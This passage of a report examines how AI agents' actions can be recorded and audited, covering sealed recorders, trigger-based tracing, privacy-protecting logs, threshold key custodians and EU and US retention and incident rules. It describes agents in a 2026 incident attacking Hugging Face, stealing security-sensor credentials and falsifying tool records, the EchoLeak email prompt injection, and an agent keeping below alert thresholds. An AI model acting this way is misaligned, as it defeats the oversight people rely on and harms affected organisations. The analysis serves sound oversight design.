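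A third possibility is that OpenAI has another log that the investigators did not see and the agents did not affect. OpenAI does not say which logs it means. If such a log exists, comparing it with the 96 transcripts would largely settle the matter.

OpenAI probably knew of the conflicting evidence, because on 19 August, a week before publication, the investigators sent it a draft with their new findings. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report in advance, so they had no chance to question the sentence.

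### OpenAI's control over the investigation

OpenAI set the period that the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions, most of them about what the agents did and why. The investigators were not asked to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to prevent another incident. They therefore could not examine why staff let the June run continue, so the only account of that decision is OpenAI's. The period excluded the week after 13 July, when agents had the best opportunity to alter records.

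Under the agreement, the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. OpenAI let them publish 30 of the more than 100 excerpts of the models' original reasoning in their private report, and they had to paraphrase the rest. To protect its intellectual property, it also withheld details of how the internal model was trained and how resets worked. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

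OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and the investigators changed some of the emphasis and tone in response. They say they knew a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their editorial decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps they had pointed out, and let them question nine of its researchers in some depth. But they could not run the internal model or search OpenAI's systems themselves.

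Other observers wanted more disclosure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's report contained almost no direct quotations of the models' reasoning and no reasoning from employees. The employees' reasoning matters more for understanding the failure to escalate. Hugging Face's chief executive called for the release of the attack's details so that others could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Publishing the whole message board would be difficult, though, because agents had posted credentials and private data from Hugging Face on it.

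Future investigators may get less access. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff around the start of October. Two had worked on its investigation of the incident, and one of those two, Tomek Korbak, was METR's technical contact. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on handling information, and did not link the firings to METR or the incident. Korbak said OpenAI had told him in person that he was fired for how he communicated with METR. In a joint letter, the three worried that OpenAI might use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. METR and Redwood had only OpenAI's permission to investigate, whereas an air accident investigator has legal powers to obtain a recorder.

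### What a sealed recorder would have changed

Suppose OpenAI had kept a recorder on separate hardware, outside the agents' reach, and had regularly sent checkpoints of its hash chain to METR. Whether this would have exposed the falsified tool records depends on where the recorder got its data. If the data had come from the same software that supplied the transcripts, the recorder would have stored the false results and only made later changes to them detectable. If it had observed commands and network traffic from outside the agents' environment, the investigators could have compared its record with the transcripts to look for mismatches. That would have been more reliable than asking an AI model to spot signs of tampering.

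Such a recorder could also have stamped each action with the time and kept its records through resets. Checkpoints would have helped the investigators check whether the transcripts OpenAI gave them had been altered. OpenAI told them it had removed nothing, and they saw no sign that it had, but they had no independent way to check. If the checkpoints had covered the message board too, the investigators could have tested whether agents altered its earlier entries in the week after 13 July.

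However, keeping the recorder out of the agents' reach would have been difficult. On 19 July, agents obtained credentials for OpenAI's security sensors, the kind of system meant to monitor them from outside. The recorder would have needed its own credentials, stored where a compromise of the research network could not expose them.

The recorder would also have needed to keep its records for a long time. An agent that works around the clock would fill the 10 GB ring buffer in the earlier example in about ten days. If OpenAI had frozen such a buffer at the start of 20 July, its records would have gone back only to 9 July. They would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but not the start of the second message board or anything from May and June. A recorder inside the agent's temporary environment might not have lasted even that long, because it could have disappeared when the run ended.

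A sealed recorder would probably not have prevented the attack. Staff already had enough information in June to stop the run, and they did not need a tamper-evident log to learn that agents had taken over the package service in July. If nobody had opened the recorder until Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, the attack would have been over for three days. If OpenAI had been the recorder's custodian, it could still have decided which dates outsiders examined and what they published.

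## Recording everything locally and sending only what a trigger selects

A system can combine local recording with continuous telemetry. Each machine keeps a full record in a ring buffer and sends the detailed records to a central system only when a trigger fires. The best-tested version comes from large websites, where one fault can involve dozens of machines and nobody knows in advance which requests will fail.

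### How Hindsight collects records after a fault

When someone posts a message on a social network, one machine may receive the request and pass parts of it to others that check the account, store the text and notify followers. A trace records what all those machines did for that request. Storing every trace centrally is expensive, so companies usually keep a random sample of 0.1% or less. They choose the sample as requests arrive, before anyone can tell which will go wrong, so it contains very few of the rare faults. They can instead send every trace to a central collector and discard the ordinary ones there, but then they pay to move and process all the data.

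Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *The Benefit of Hindsight*, describe a tracing system called Hindsight that avoids most of this cost. Writing a record to a machine's own memory is cheap, and most of the expense comes from sending and processing it. Hindsight therefore works as follows:

1. The first machine gives the request a number, which travels with it to every other machine.
2. Each machine writes detailed records under that number into a fixed block of its own memory. It also saves a "breadcrumb", the address of another machine that handled the request.
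3. If nothing goes wrong, the machine eventually overwrites the records, starting with the request that has been inactive longest.
4. If a machine detects a symptom, such as an error or an unusually slow response, it fires a trigger containing the request's number.
5. A central coordinator follows the breadcrumbs and tells each machine involved to keep its part of the trace.
6. Those machines send their parts to the collector.

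The coordinator has to reach every machine before any of them overwrites its part of a trace, because an incomplete trace is of little use. In the tests this took less than a tenth of a second, even under heavy overload. If the machines have more triggered traces than they can send, each one calculates the same priority for a trace from the request's number, so they all drop the same traces and the others stay complete.

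A trigger can also fetch related requests. In one test, the researchers sent a burst of ten slow requests that held up a queue. The trigger fired on an ordinary request waiting behind them, and Hindsight fetched the requests that had gone through just before, including all ten slow ones. Investigators of AI agents need something similar, because damage that appears in one session may have started in another.

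### What the tests measured

Zhang and colleagues ran 93 simulated services, modeled on data from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, and randomly marked 1% of requests as faulty. The table gives the share of faulty requests for which each method captured a complete trace.

| Requests per second | Random 1% sample | Send everything, then select | Hindsight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | About 1% | About 100% | 99–100% |
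| 2,000 | About 1% | 71% | 99–100% |
| 3,000 | About 1% | 28% | 99–100% |
| Peak load | About 1% | Fewer than the random sample | 99–100% |

As traffic grew, the central collector could not keep up and lost parts of most traces. Hindsight used at most 2.6 MB/s of network capacity, compared with up to 78 MB/s for sending everything, and lowered the services' maximum throughput by less than 3.5%.

These figures measure how well Hindsight collects data. They provide little evidence of how well it detects faults, because the test software marked the faulty requests and fired the trigger for each one. Simple triggers for errors and slow responses worked in separate tests, but those symptoms are easy to define.

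Hindsight also depends on triggers firing quickly. With 10 MB of memory per machine, it captured nearly every trace when the trigger fired immediately, 58% when the trigger was half a second late, and under 20% at 0.6 seconds. With 100 MB, it captured more than 90% even when the trigger was three seconds late. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the default of 1 GB holds about the last minute of traces, which is long enough for a server error but not for a leak discovered a month later. The records survive a crash of the program being traced, but not of the whole machine.

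VictoriaMetrics (2026), a monitoring software company, built a prototype that keeps the detailed records on disk, where space is cheaper. For each step of a request, the machine sends the collector only 33 bytes: the trace's number, the start and end times, and a status code. The collector uses these to select which full records to fetch. This cut network traffic by 70%, but it leaves the collector with little information. A status code can show that a step failed, but not that a successful step sent the wrong file. VictoriaMetrics suggests letting each machine make some of the selections, using details it does not send. An agent's recorder could do the same by scanning the full transcript on the laptop and sending only the result.

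### Hiding personal data with Proteus

Even a small selection of an agent's records can expose sensitive information. *Soei* (2026), a paper on logging for AI coding agents, found strings resembling passwords or keys in 16 of 45 sessions. These strings appeared in 1,326 records. Only 44 of those records were prompts from people, and the rest were messages and tool calls in which the agents had repeated the strings.

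*Proteus* (Goutam, Kippen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to protect personal data in device logs without making the logs useless. It is based on the idea that an investigator often needs to know that two events involved the same account, but not whose account it was.

When a phone is about to log a failed login by alice@example.com, for example, Proteus first replaces the address with a token computed from the address and a secret key that stays on the phone. The same address always produces the same token. Proteus then encrypts the token with a key that changes daily, so someone who copies the log on several days cannot tell that the same account keeps appearing.

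To give an investigator access, the phone sends the key for a chosen start date. Each day's key produces the next, as in Schneier and Kelsey's method, so the investigator can decrypt tokens from that date to the present, but not earlier ones. The phone then replaces its root key so that the investigator cannot decrypt later tokens. The investigator might learn that 40 login attempts on one account failed, without learning that the account was Alice's.

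In a test on 30.3 million Android log entries, Proteus increased the size of the log files by 2.41%. It added a median of 0.2 milliseconds per message on three Android devices released between 2017 and 2022.

The prototype finds personal data by matching patterns. This works for email addresses and device numbers, but it would miss a sentence about a relative's divorce in an agent's transcript. Timestamps and the rest of each entry stay readable. The design assumes that the operating system has not been compromised. The tests simulated the hardware secret behind the keys because Android gave ordinary apps no stable way to use the real one. Each phone has its own token key, so an investigator cannot match an account across two phones.

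An intruder who takes over the phone could apparently decrypt some earlier days' entries, although Goutam and colleagues argue otherwise. In their protocol, the phone grants access to past days by recreating those days' keys from a stored root key. An intruder who copied the root key could do the same, back to the last time the phone granted access. The phone also stores the token key, which would let the intruder test guesses about whose account each token represents.

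### Sending changes of state

*Agent-Native Telemetry* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system that keeps longer text locally and only short, signed notes of what changed in the central record. The system is designed to supply information to AI agents that run computer systems and does not record their reasoning, but the same split between local and central records would also suit an agent's recorder.

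Suppose a payment service goes from "ready" to "degraded" because only one of its three copies is working. An ordinary log entry repeats a label for every value and can take hundreds of bytes. He and Yu's format sends only the values, in a fixed order, and the reader uses a shared definition to look up what each position means. In this format, the entry for this change takes 18 bytes. Long text, such as an error report, stays on the machine until a change of state or a broken rule triggers its upload. The central record includes a fingerprint of the text so that a reader can check the text against it.

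The sender also numbers the records, links them in a hash chain and signs them in batches, while the collector stores checkpoints elsewhere. If the sequence is complete and contains no failure, a reader can conclude that the monitoring software recorded none. With ordinary logs, the record of a failure might have been lost. He and Yu tested this by asking AI models 60 times whether a healthy service had failed. The models wrongly blamed the service 26.7% of the time when using conventional telemetry, but never when using the new format.

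The average record shrank from 512 bytes in a common text format to 18 bytes in the new format, a 96.4% reduction. The new format was also 87.6% smaller than a compact binary format that companies already use. The system detected all 500 alterations that the researchers made to stored records. Keeping untrusted text out of the main record also helped protect the model from planted instructions, which misled it in 31 of 50 trials with the text format and in none with the new one.

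However, all 500 alterations came after signing, and He and Yu assume that the sender and collector are honest. The system also misses anything nobody set it up to record. This is a bigger problem for AI agents than for servers because designers cannot list in advance everything an agent might do.

### A sealed transcript on a laptop

Suppose a company runs an AI agent on its laptops and puts a recorder on each one, under an account that the agent cannot use. The recorder has the 10 GB ring buffer from the earlier example, which holds about 31 working days of records.

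| Data | When it leaves the laptop | Who can read it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full transcript | Never as a whole | The employee |
| Signed checkpoint | Hourly, and when a trigger fires | The security team, though it contains no text |
| Counts of tool calls, failed commands, deleted files and bytes sent outside the company | Hourly | The security team |
| Encrypted copy of the last four hours | When a trigger fires | Any two of three custodians acting together |

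A checkpoint with its signature and the four counts fits in 128 bytes. Checkpoints total about 1 kB over an eight-hour day, compared with 320 MB of transcript. Uber's sensor uploads the sessions themselves every hour.

The trigger fires if an agent has more than 100 failed commands or sends more than 50 MB outside the company within an hour. The laptop then immediately encrypts and uploads the last four hours of recordings, so that nobody can delete the evidence while the custodians decide whether to approve reading it.

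The custodians are the security team, a staff representative and an outside auditor, and each holds one share of the decryption key. In a simplified version, the key is the number 7 and the shares are points on the line y = 7 + 4x: (1, 11), (2, 15) and (3, 19). Any two shares are enough to draw the line and find the key, which is where the line crosses the vertical axis. One share isn't enough, because many lines pass through a single point. Real systems use much larger numbers and a kind of arithmetic in which one share reveals nothing about the key. In *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (2026), which proposes shared control for collecting signatures in confidence, the trustees create the key jointly so that no one ever holds all of it.

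Requiring two custodians stops the security team from browsing transcripts alone, and having a third means one lost share does not block an investigation. Two custodians could still open a transcript secretly. *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (2023) analyzes a remedy in which every decryption request must appear in a log that the person concerned can check. The custodians could also limit what they pass on. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted logs in an incident report and saving fuller ones for investigators who need them.

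*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a similar split for agents that act under legal agreements. A central system receives a fingerprint of each message, while an encrypted recording stays on the agent's side and can be opened only on terms the parties have agreed to. It cites the rules for flight recorders as its model.

### A noisy fault and a quiet leak

On Tuesday at 13:05, an agent updates a settings file with the wrong database address. At 14:05, another session tries to copy records to that database. Every attempt fails, and the agent keeps retrying. At 14:12, it passes 100 failed commands and the trigger fires.

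The laptop sends a checkpoint and the encrypted transcript of the four hours. The security team can't read the transcript yet, but the alert includes the laptop's name and the number of failures, so they can call the employee and stop the agent. Later that afternoon, the security team and the staff representative agree to open the transcript. They check it against the checkpoints and find the 13:05 edit that caused the failures. They would have missed the edit if the laptop had sent only the failing session.

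On Wednesday, an agent is writing a public bug report for a software supplier. To illustrate the problem, it pastes in 200 rows from a customer list, about 15 kB. Every command succeeds and the upload is far below 50 MB, so no trigger fires.

A customer finds the list online 45 working days later. By then the buffer has overwritten the transcript, and the company cannot recover it from the checkpoints. The bug report still shows which account posted it and when, but the company can no longer tell whether the employee asked the agent to include the customer data or the agent added it unprompted.

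### When no trigger fires

Quiet harms like this one are common. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) examined 36 public AI incidents and found that no monitoring alert had fired in 19 of them. People discovered those 19 through audits, manual reviews or complaints.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 failures in a personal assistant that Wu runs. They went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days, and a person looking at the output caught about 70% of them. In one case, an error page got into the material for a news digest, and the model turned it into a confident report about a crisis at Hugging Face. The cases show how an agent can turn an error that a trigger might have caught into normal-looking output. Wu studied only silent failures in a single system, so the cases cannot establish how common such failures are.

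Better triggers would catch some of these harms. Lowering the upload limit to 10 kB would catch the customer list, but also a lot of ordinary work. A more precise method is to add a few invented customers to the list and have a trigger fire whenever their names appear in outgoing text. But the company has to think of this beforehand, and past incidents are a biased guide. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalog of faults in the services that run AI models, notes that the faults people find and fix are mostly the ones that monitoring was built to detect. An agent that knew the limits could also stay below them, for example by sending 40 MB an hour.

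A longer buffer is the simplest safeguard. Tripling it to 30 GB would keep about 94 working days of recordings, long enough to cover the customer's complaint. But it would leave three times as much private material on the laptop for a thief or a court to obtain, and it helps only if someone notices the harm.

Random audits do not depend on anyone noticing a problem first. If the custodians open 1% of sessions at random, they have only a 1% chance of opening the session with the customer list. If agents made the same mistake in 100 sessions, the chance of opening at least one would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Audits are therefore much better at finding repeated mistakes than single events. Auditors can also estimate how much the triggers miss. If they read 1,000 random sessions in which no trigger fired and find no harm, the true rate of harm in such sessions is probably below 0.3%. At 10,000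 sessions a day, that could still mean up to 30 harmful ones daily. The drawback of random audits is that people read the private work of employees who have done nothing to prompt it.

Reports from outsiders can also act as triggers if they arrive in time and someone has the authority to act on them. If the customer had complained after ten working days, the transcript would still have existed, but the company would have had to find the right laptop, perhaps among 1,000. The account on the bug report might have identified it, but not if several employees shared that account. Adding destination addresses to the hourly counts would narrow the search, but it would also show the security team which sites each employee's agent contacts. Alternatively, the company could have every laptop preserve its records from the day in question, and the custodians could open only those from laptops that might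 be involved.

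## What laws and proposals require to be kept

For most AI agents, whoever runs the recorder decides what it keeps and for how long. The EU's AI Act will require logs for some systems and set a minimum period for keeping them. California, New York and Illinois instead require AI developers to report certain incidents. Several proposals would cover many more agents, but none is law.

### Which logs the EU AI Act requires

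The Act's logging rules apply only to "high-risk" AI systems. These are mainly systems used for sensitive purposes, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, or built into regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that screens job applicants would normally count as high-risk, but a coding agent on a company laptop normally would not.

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. The Act lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who checked the result. For other systems,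 appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, suggests logging each time the model produces an output, and tracking the training runs and datasets behind the model so that an investigator can trace a bad result to its source.

The provider supplies the system, and the deployer uses it in its work. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 19* and the European Commission's *Article 26*, each must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change that period. If a recruitment agency runs a screening agent on its own servers and the logs stay there, the agency must keep them and the software company has nothing to keep. If the software company hosts the agent, it probably has most of the duty. A person who uses an agent only for private purposes is not a deployer and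 does not have to keep logs.

Six months is about 130 working days. At the 320 MB a day assumed in the earlier example, an agent would need about 42 GB, compared with 10 GB for the 31-day buffer. To keep six months of logs despite bursts of activity, the recorder would have to delete by age instead of size and add space when necessary. With the same average delay as in that example, six months of logs would cover about 99.8% of incidents, up from 79% with the smaller buffer.

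Storage is a small part of the cost. At an assumed two cents per gigabyte per month, 42 GB would cost 84 cents a month. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules mainly because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to prepare, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

| High-risk systems | When the logging rules apply |
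| --- | --- |
| Sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |
| Other older systems | Only after a significant change in design |

An "older" system is one that was on the market or in use before the rules applied to its category. Developers update agents often, so there may be disputes over which updates count as significant.

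For machinery, which can include robots, the same amendments instead oblige the European Commission to add AI requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the Act's provisions on logging and incident reports. Some robots may therefore have to carry the recorder Winfield wanted, but only where the AI is a safety component or the machine itself counts as a high-risk AI system.

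A technical standard could settle details that the Act leaves open. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, was still a draft in 2025. Following it would create a legal presumption of compliance only if European standards bodies adopted it and the Commission then listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

### Tamper evidence and monitoring

None of these articles requires a tamper-evident log, so a plain text file that the deployer can edit could satisfy Article 12. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to alter how they work. A regulator might apply that requirement to logs, but it would not stop a deployer from editing its own file. The Act allows fines for giving authorities false information, but without checkpoints or another independent record, an authority might not be able to tell that a log was false.

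The Act does not require central storage, so a local recorder would meet the retention requirement if it kept logs for six months. But Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, so they could not wait until something went wrong to read the logs. The article does not require live analysis or set a frequency for monitoring, and a weekly review might be enough for some products but not others. Continuous telemetry would satisfy both duties if the central system kept the logs for six months. A monitor that checked activity but stored nothing would not meet the retention requirement.

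Six months of detailed logs about job applicants would be a privacy risk. The Act reduces this risk by requiring logs only of events relevant to its stated purposes. A deployer could record an application's number, the agent's score and the reason for rejection, and leave out the text of the CV. That would limit what a leak could reveal about applicants, but an applicant who alleged discrimination might need the text to prove what the agent had read.

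### Incident reports in the EU

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Before informing the authorities, the provider may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect later analysis of the cause. This protects evidence inside the system, but it doesn't stop a recorder from routinely overwriting old entries, because that isn't part of an investigation, so the six-month retention rule is the main protection for the logs.

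Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track and document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. The article sets no period for keeping transcripts. These duties began on 2 August 2025, according to Prighter's *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113)*, and the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the 2026 amendments did not postpone them. Either design would satisfy Article 55 if it preserved enough to explain an incident.

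The Hugging Face incident has exposed two weaknesses in this duty. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) explains that OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. The first weakness is that OpenAI may not have had to report the attack. The Act defines a serious incident by harms such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property, and the attack arguably caused none of these. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches but is not binding. The second weakness, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, is that the duty begins only once a company places a model on the market. OpenAI never did that with the internal model behind most of the attack.

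The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office a power similar to a legal hold. The office usually supervises AI systems whose developer also makes the underlying general-purpose model, as Anthropic does with Claude Code. It can order the developer to retain data needed to check compliance with the Act, and it can copy records during an inspection and fine a company that refuses. The office may use this information only for the purposes of the Act, which helps protect privacy, but the company still has to store the data, which could leak.

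### California, New York and Illinois

All three state laws apply to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. They require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their safety standards.

| Law | In force | Deadline for reporting an incident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
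| New York's RAISE Act | Start of 2027 | 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | 72 hours |

In *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare, LaRoche (2026) argues that these laws require incident reports without specifying what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. SB 53 supports this argument. Its incident reports must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A developer could provide all this and then delete the transcripts. SB 53 does have a five-year retention rule, but it covers information that developers redact from their published safety documents, not agents' logs.

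Other legal duties partly fill the gap. After the Hugging Face attack, 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general later sent a subpoena, The Next Web reported. Illinois also requires an annual independent audit, which may encourage developers to keep logs to prove they followed their own safety standards. But neither a subpoena nor an audit can recover logs a developer has already deleted.

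LaRoche is largely right about evidence, but the laws' narrow definition of an incident may be a bigger problem. SB 53 counts a loss of control as an incident if it causes death or injury, and a model's deception of its developer only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Fischer and Presta note that New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition and that no case of an AI agent breaking out has clearly met it. A duty to preserve evidence would therefore achieve little unless legislators also broadened the definition. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI kept most of the relevant transcripts even though none of these laws clearly required it to.

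Developers could reasonably object to storing every transcript in case one becomes important. A less demanding rule would require them to preserve transcripts of the affected runs as soon as staff suspect an incident, and to keep all others for a short minimum period. Privacy is a weaker objection for test runs, because they usually involve no customers.

Either design satisfies the state laws, since they do not prescribe logs. Telemetry would make it easier to gather the facts within 72 hours, particularly if the agents ran on hundreds of machines. But the deadlines generally start when the developer learns of the incident, so a company that rarely checks its agents can notice harm months late and still report it on time.

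### Research proposals on what to retain

Chan and colleagues suggest that companies that provide agents to users keep activity logs, with more detail for riskier work. Providers of tools and online services could keep logs too, since they see the effects of an agent's requests. Some harms emerge slowly, so logs may have to outlast the agent. In one of their examples, an agent hires staff for a company over several years, and its bias shows only when someone compares many of its decisions. A short ring buffer wouldn't hold enough decisions to compare, so the company would need a long-lived archive, local or central.

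Agents that people run on their own machines are harder to cover, because a user can run a downloaded model without any company seeing its inputs and outputs. Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud providers could look for customers running large numbers of agents and ask for proof that they keep logs. Banks and other services could also refuse agents that lack a trusted identifier. These checks would work with local recorders, because the user would have to prove that a log exists but would not have to upload its contents. They would miss a single agent that runs on a home computer and never needs a restricted service. An agent could also avoid the identifier check by using a website the way a person would.

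The privacy objection is serious because a few cloud companies dominate the market, and monitoring their customers would come close to monitoring much of society. Chan and colleagues respond that identifiers could be required only for dangerous tools, and that rules could focus on businesses. They also suggest free software for adding identifiers, which would reduce small users' costs and their dependence on large providers. They recommend further study and voluntary standards before any general mandate.

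Ezell and colleagues make a more specific proposal, that developers and deployers store the complete inputs and outputs of the model and of the software around it, including any safety filters, for investigators to use. Their example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal confidential data without the user clicking anything. Public notices described the flaw but not why the safeguards had failed. To find out, an investigator would need the email as the model received it, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and the output.

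Ezell and colleagues recommend a default retention period that developers can extend when an incident needs investigation. They do not specify its length, but they cite Anthropic's default of 30 days for business customers, which it extends to as much as two years when it detects a violation of its rules. They would also allow longer storage for risky work, such as financial decisions or purchases from a user's account. Deleting routine logs sooner would answer part of the objection about cost and privacy, but it could also remove records of incidents that start in work nobody considered risky.

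Either design could meet these recommendations if the recorder captured enough detail and the records lasted until someone asked for them. Zero data retention could meet them only if the customer kept the logs. Ezell and colleagues accept that zero data retention may make a full investigation impossible, and suggest that providers offer it only to carefully selected customers to reduce misuse. Selecting customers would do less to prevent accidents, because a trustworthy customer's agent can still delete the wrong database.

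### An industry scheme based on aviation

In August 2026, an alliance of more than 120 organizations, including Nvidia and Cisco, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a scheme for sharing reports on AI agents. Under the draft described in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would report agents that enter other organizations' systems without permission or expose confidential information, along with certain near misses. They would have to report even if the agent believed the system was a simulation.

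Members would preserve the prompts, tool calls, permissions and credentials involved. They would notify affected organizations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. Where appropriate, they would publish a preliminary account within 30 days, and they would report on repairs within 90 days. These requirements would clearly cover the Medicare intrusion. OpenAI waited about a month after discovering it to tell the Australian government and, according to Fischer and Presta, sent the news to a general public inbox.

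Nvidia's Justin Boitano told Axios that SAFE is modeled on NASA's aviation safety reporting system, and compared the harness around an agent to a flight recorder. NASA collects confidential reports from pilots and other aviation workers, but a separate agency, the NTSB, investigates accidents and reads the recorders. The FAA also generally waives penalties for accidental violations that people promptly report to NASA. SAFE offers its members no such protection, so a company could supply evidence for a lawsuit against itself. Another Nvidia executive said there had been little pushback, but companies with more to hide may not join.

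The harness is also a weaker recorder than an aircraft's flight recorder, because agents may be able to falsify what it stores, as some did in July 2026. SAFE would accept either a local or a central record, but its duty to preserve evidence would be more useful if the record were made where the agent could not reach it. Preserving credentials is also risky, because a thief who copied the evidence could use any credentials that were still valid. Members could reduce that risk by replacing the credentials immediately and storing only fingerprints of the old ones.

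Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, wants the law to go further and make companies publish agents' traces, including what engineers asked the agents to do. Publication would let outsiders check a company's account, but it would also expose any private data in the traces.

### Auditability in the Singapore Consensus

More than 100 contributors from 13 countries agreed on the Singapore Consensus, a set of AI safety research priorities. Its July 2026 edition (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) added ten principles for managing AI agents. One is auditability, which means that authorized people can reconstruct and verify an agent's actions while it runs and afterwards.

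Under the consensus, developers should record tool calls, results and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected, and give users a way to inspect what the agent did. Deployers should protect the log, make it tamper-evident and set up alerts. A local recorder with outside checkpoints could meet these recommendations if it also let authorized people inspect current activity and sent alerts. A sealed recorder opened only after an accident would not be enough, nor would telemetry without tamper evidence.

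Bengio and colleagues say regulators are converging on automatic, tamper-evident audit trails. They cite Article 12 as one example, but this overstates what the article requires. The consensus is not binding, so a company that wants only to comply with the law can still choose an editable log.

Detailed logs can also attract attackers, since they may contain users' messages and sensitive settings. Bengio and colleagues cite Google's advice to secure the logs separately from the agent. They also cite an OpenAI proposal for a ledger that users can check afterwards, which avoids the delay of approving each step. However, users who rely on the ledger see each action too late to stop it.

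When several agents work together, the consensus makes whoever runs the coordinating software responsible for keeping their logs consistent. This suits a company that assigns tasks to a known group of agents, but it would not have worked in July 2026, when hundreds of agents coordinated through a message board that no person had set up.
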